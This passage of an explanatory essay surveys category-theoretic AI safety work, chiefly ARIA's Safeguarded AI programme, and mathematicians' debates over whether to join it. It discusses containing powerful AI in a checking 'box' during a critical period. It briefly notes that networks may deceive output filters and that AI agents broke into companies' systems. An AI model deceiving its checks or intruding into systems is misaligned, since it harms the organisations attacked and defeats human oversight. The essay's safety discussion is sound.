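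He argued first that mathematical research helps more practical work. Theorists were years ahead in identifying many problems that people now study in machine learning, and their arguments have also influenced policy. Second, nobody knows how much time is left. If time is short, every approach is less likely to succeed, and good policy might provide more. Third, methods that keep roughly human-level AI under control for ten or twenty years may fail with much more capable systems, and theorists could use those years to prepare.

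Manheim also argued that theory takes little away from other safety research, because work on language models was not short of money and people suited to mathematics were not always suited to machine learning. He conceded that agent foundations was unlikely to make AI safe within a few years, and that neglecting urgent work for it would be foolish.

His argument from influence applies poorly to the categorical work, whose ideas have so far led to few experiments on AI systems. His argument about uncertain time is better, but it assumes that somebody will use policy to slow things down if necessary. Dalrymple once made a similar assumption about international coordination, but no longer thinks such coordination is politically feasible.

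A reader asked Manheim whether language models might soon speed up theoretical safety research. He replied that they could, but he didn't expect them to help safety more than capabilities. Dalrymple is more hopeful, and built his revised plan partly around AI systems that write proofs.

Some safety researchers have responded to the shortage of time by trying to prove something weaker. The "Shallow review" describes an agenda at the UK's AI Security Institute motivated by the worry that formal verification may be too hard, and lists Dalrymple among the people involved. The researchers try to prove that a safety process would work in the limit, given enough good data, training time and network capacity. Such a proof would show little about any particular system, but it doesn't require a complete model of the world.

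ARIA's own history supports the complaint about time when it is applied to the original plan for the most powerful AI. The agency cancelled its machine-learning strand because general-purpose models improved so quickly. The complaint is much weaker against the newer applications, because people will need secure firewalls and reliable power grids for decades, and a better method of checking them would still be useful if it came five years late.

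### Checking the job or shaping the goal

Moby-Dick had asked about a different problem. If someone manages to give an AI system ethical rules, and the system can rewrite its own code, it could delete them. The user suggested "lative logic", a formal system by Patrik Eklund that uses category theory and is meant to prevent a system from rewriting its rules once they are in place. But a logic like this can only bind a system that keeps running it, and a program that can replace its own code may be able to replace the logic too, unless something outside the program prevents it.

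Baez recommended Safeguarded AI in reply, but said it was "not exactly about" alignment. He described it as a way to tell an AI exactly what you want done and then check that it has done exactly that. He also thought that most people working on both category theory and AI safety were involved in it. If he is right, most of the effort in this area goes into checking an AI's work rather than shaping its goals.

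Capucci described the programme similarly in a comment under Baez's *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, calling it "next-gen control theory". He said it aims to use machine learning to run industrial processes that have to be safe and are currently wasteful, such as balancing a power grid, which human experts mostly do now. He thought much of the toolkit already existed and that the novelty was mostly in combining all the methods.

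A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* wrote that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda". That seems too strong after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems, since security helps contain such agents. But a secure firewall doesn't change what an AI system inside it is trying to do.

Another reader of Baez's post, signing as Alex, thought filtering a network's output would not be enough because networks can be deceptive, and wanted a detailed mathematical theory of what happens inside them. Baez answered that Dalrymple was deliberately leaving open how powerful AI would work. Baez compared the AI to a genie and said Dalrymple was designing only the box that checks its answers.

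Dalrymple intends the box for what he calls a critical middle period, when AI systems would be too dangerous to connect to the internet, or even to talk to freely, but people could still contain them with serious effort. A good enough check would make the system's goals matter less during that period, but it would not provide a way to build a system that is safe to release.

The complaint about goals therefore has the best support of the three, at least against ARIA's programme, because people who know the programme well describe it the same way. It is a fair objection only if someone presents the programme as a solution to alignment. It does not apply to Cartesian frames and the other categorical theories of agency, which are attempts to explain what agents and goals are, but those theories are more open to the charge that they lack evidence.

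### Whether to take part

Category theorists have argued among themselves about whether they should do this work at all. Baez helped invent much of the mathematics that Safeguarded AI uses, but decided not to join. In August 2025 he wrote that he had always preferred to avoid anything related to AI. He thought the programme might make AI better or have various bad effects, and was watching it with "profoundly mixed emotions".

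A reader, Colin Rust, asked him to say more. Rust accepted that a technique meant for safety can make AI more capable. A common example is training chatbots on human ratings, which made them better behaved but also much more useful. But he thought someone who aims at safety is surely more likely to promote it than someone who aims at capabilities.

Baez agreed, and was glad that ARIA was paying category theorists to work on safety instead of capabilities. But he pointed out that they could also leave applied category theory, or choose applications that are likely to do good, such as measuring biodiversity or modelling epidemics.

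His own career shows why this is harder than it sounds. The methods his team uses in epidemiology also helped inspire Myers's double operadic theory. Mathematics this general is easy to apply to other subjects, and its inventor has little control over where others apply it.

Baez thought a mathematician could respond in three ways: develop powerful methods and try to steer them towards good uses, avoid developing them if the possible harm is too great, or develop them without trying to influence how they are used. He rejected the third as avoiding responsibility and was undecided between the other two. He enjoys the mathematics of music, which is unlikely to hurt anyone, but felt that working only on such subjects would also be shirking.

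In reply, Capucci, who works on the programme, agreed that category theorists work at such a general level that they cannot rule out harmful uses, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that society has given mathematicians time and money, which they would waste by retreating to an ivory tower. The best they can do, he said, is encourage good applications and be politically active, so that people use the resulting power well. He allowed that he might be "young and delusional", but seriously believed that more good than harm would come of it.

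Capucci gives a good reason to work on something useful, but it applies equally to epidemics or biodiversity. Baez has chosen to stay out of the programme, but that doesn't prevent others from using his mathematics in it. Neither proposed a way to control what others do with the theory, and there may not be one. Someone who wants to do harm rarely needs category theory. The most likely danger is more ordinary, since tools that make AI easier to trust will probably lead people to use it more, including where the specification is poor.

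The theory is already spreading to other uses of AI. In March 2026, Baez published guest posts by William Waites on a blog he helps run. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) continues Waites's account of a language for coordinating groups of AI agents. Each channel in the language has a type that specifies what kind of message it can carry, and the agents are arrows that keep track of their own state. Type checking can detect a connection between two agents that don't fit together, but not whether the agents are doing something worthwhile.

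Alexander Prähauser objected to the whole enterprise in a November 2025 comment on Baez's post. He saw AI as a symptom of a crisis in capitalism, and expected attempts to control it within capitalism to become authoritarian. He also asked whether scientists had begun to worry only when machines threatened their own work, after helping to mechanise everyone else's. The question of who will write the specifications remains even if one rejects his politics. Dalrymple's plan for ARIA leaves that to public deliberation, which the mathematics can't organise or replace.

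That same month Baez wrote on Azimuth that the programme's researchers were meeting ten minutes' walk from him. He said it felt funny not to be involved, but it was his choice and he was happier watching. He still hopes to steer the mathematics in a different direction. He told Wolchover that people treat living things as machines, focusing on the part that produces what they want and ignoring the waste and the source of the energy. In an ecosystem one creature's waste is another's food, and a gene has many roles at once. Baez doesn't think the mathematics to understand such systems exists yet, and he would like to develop it.
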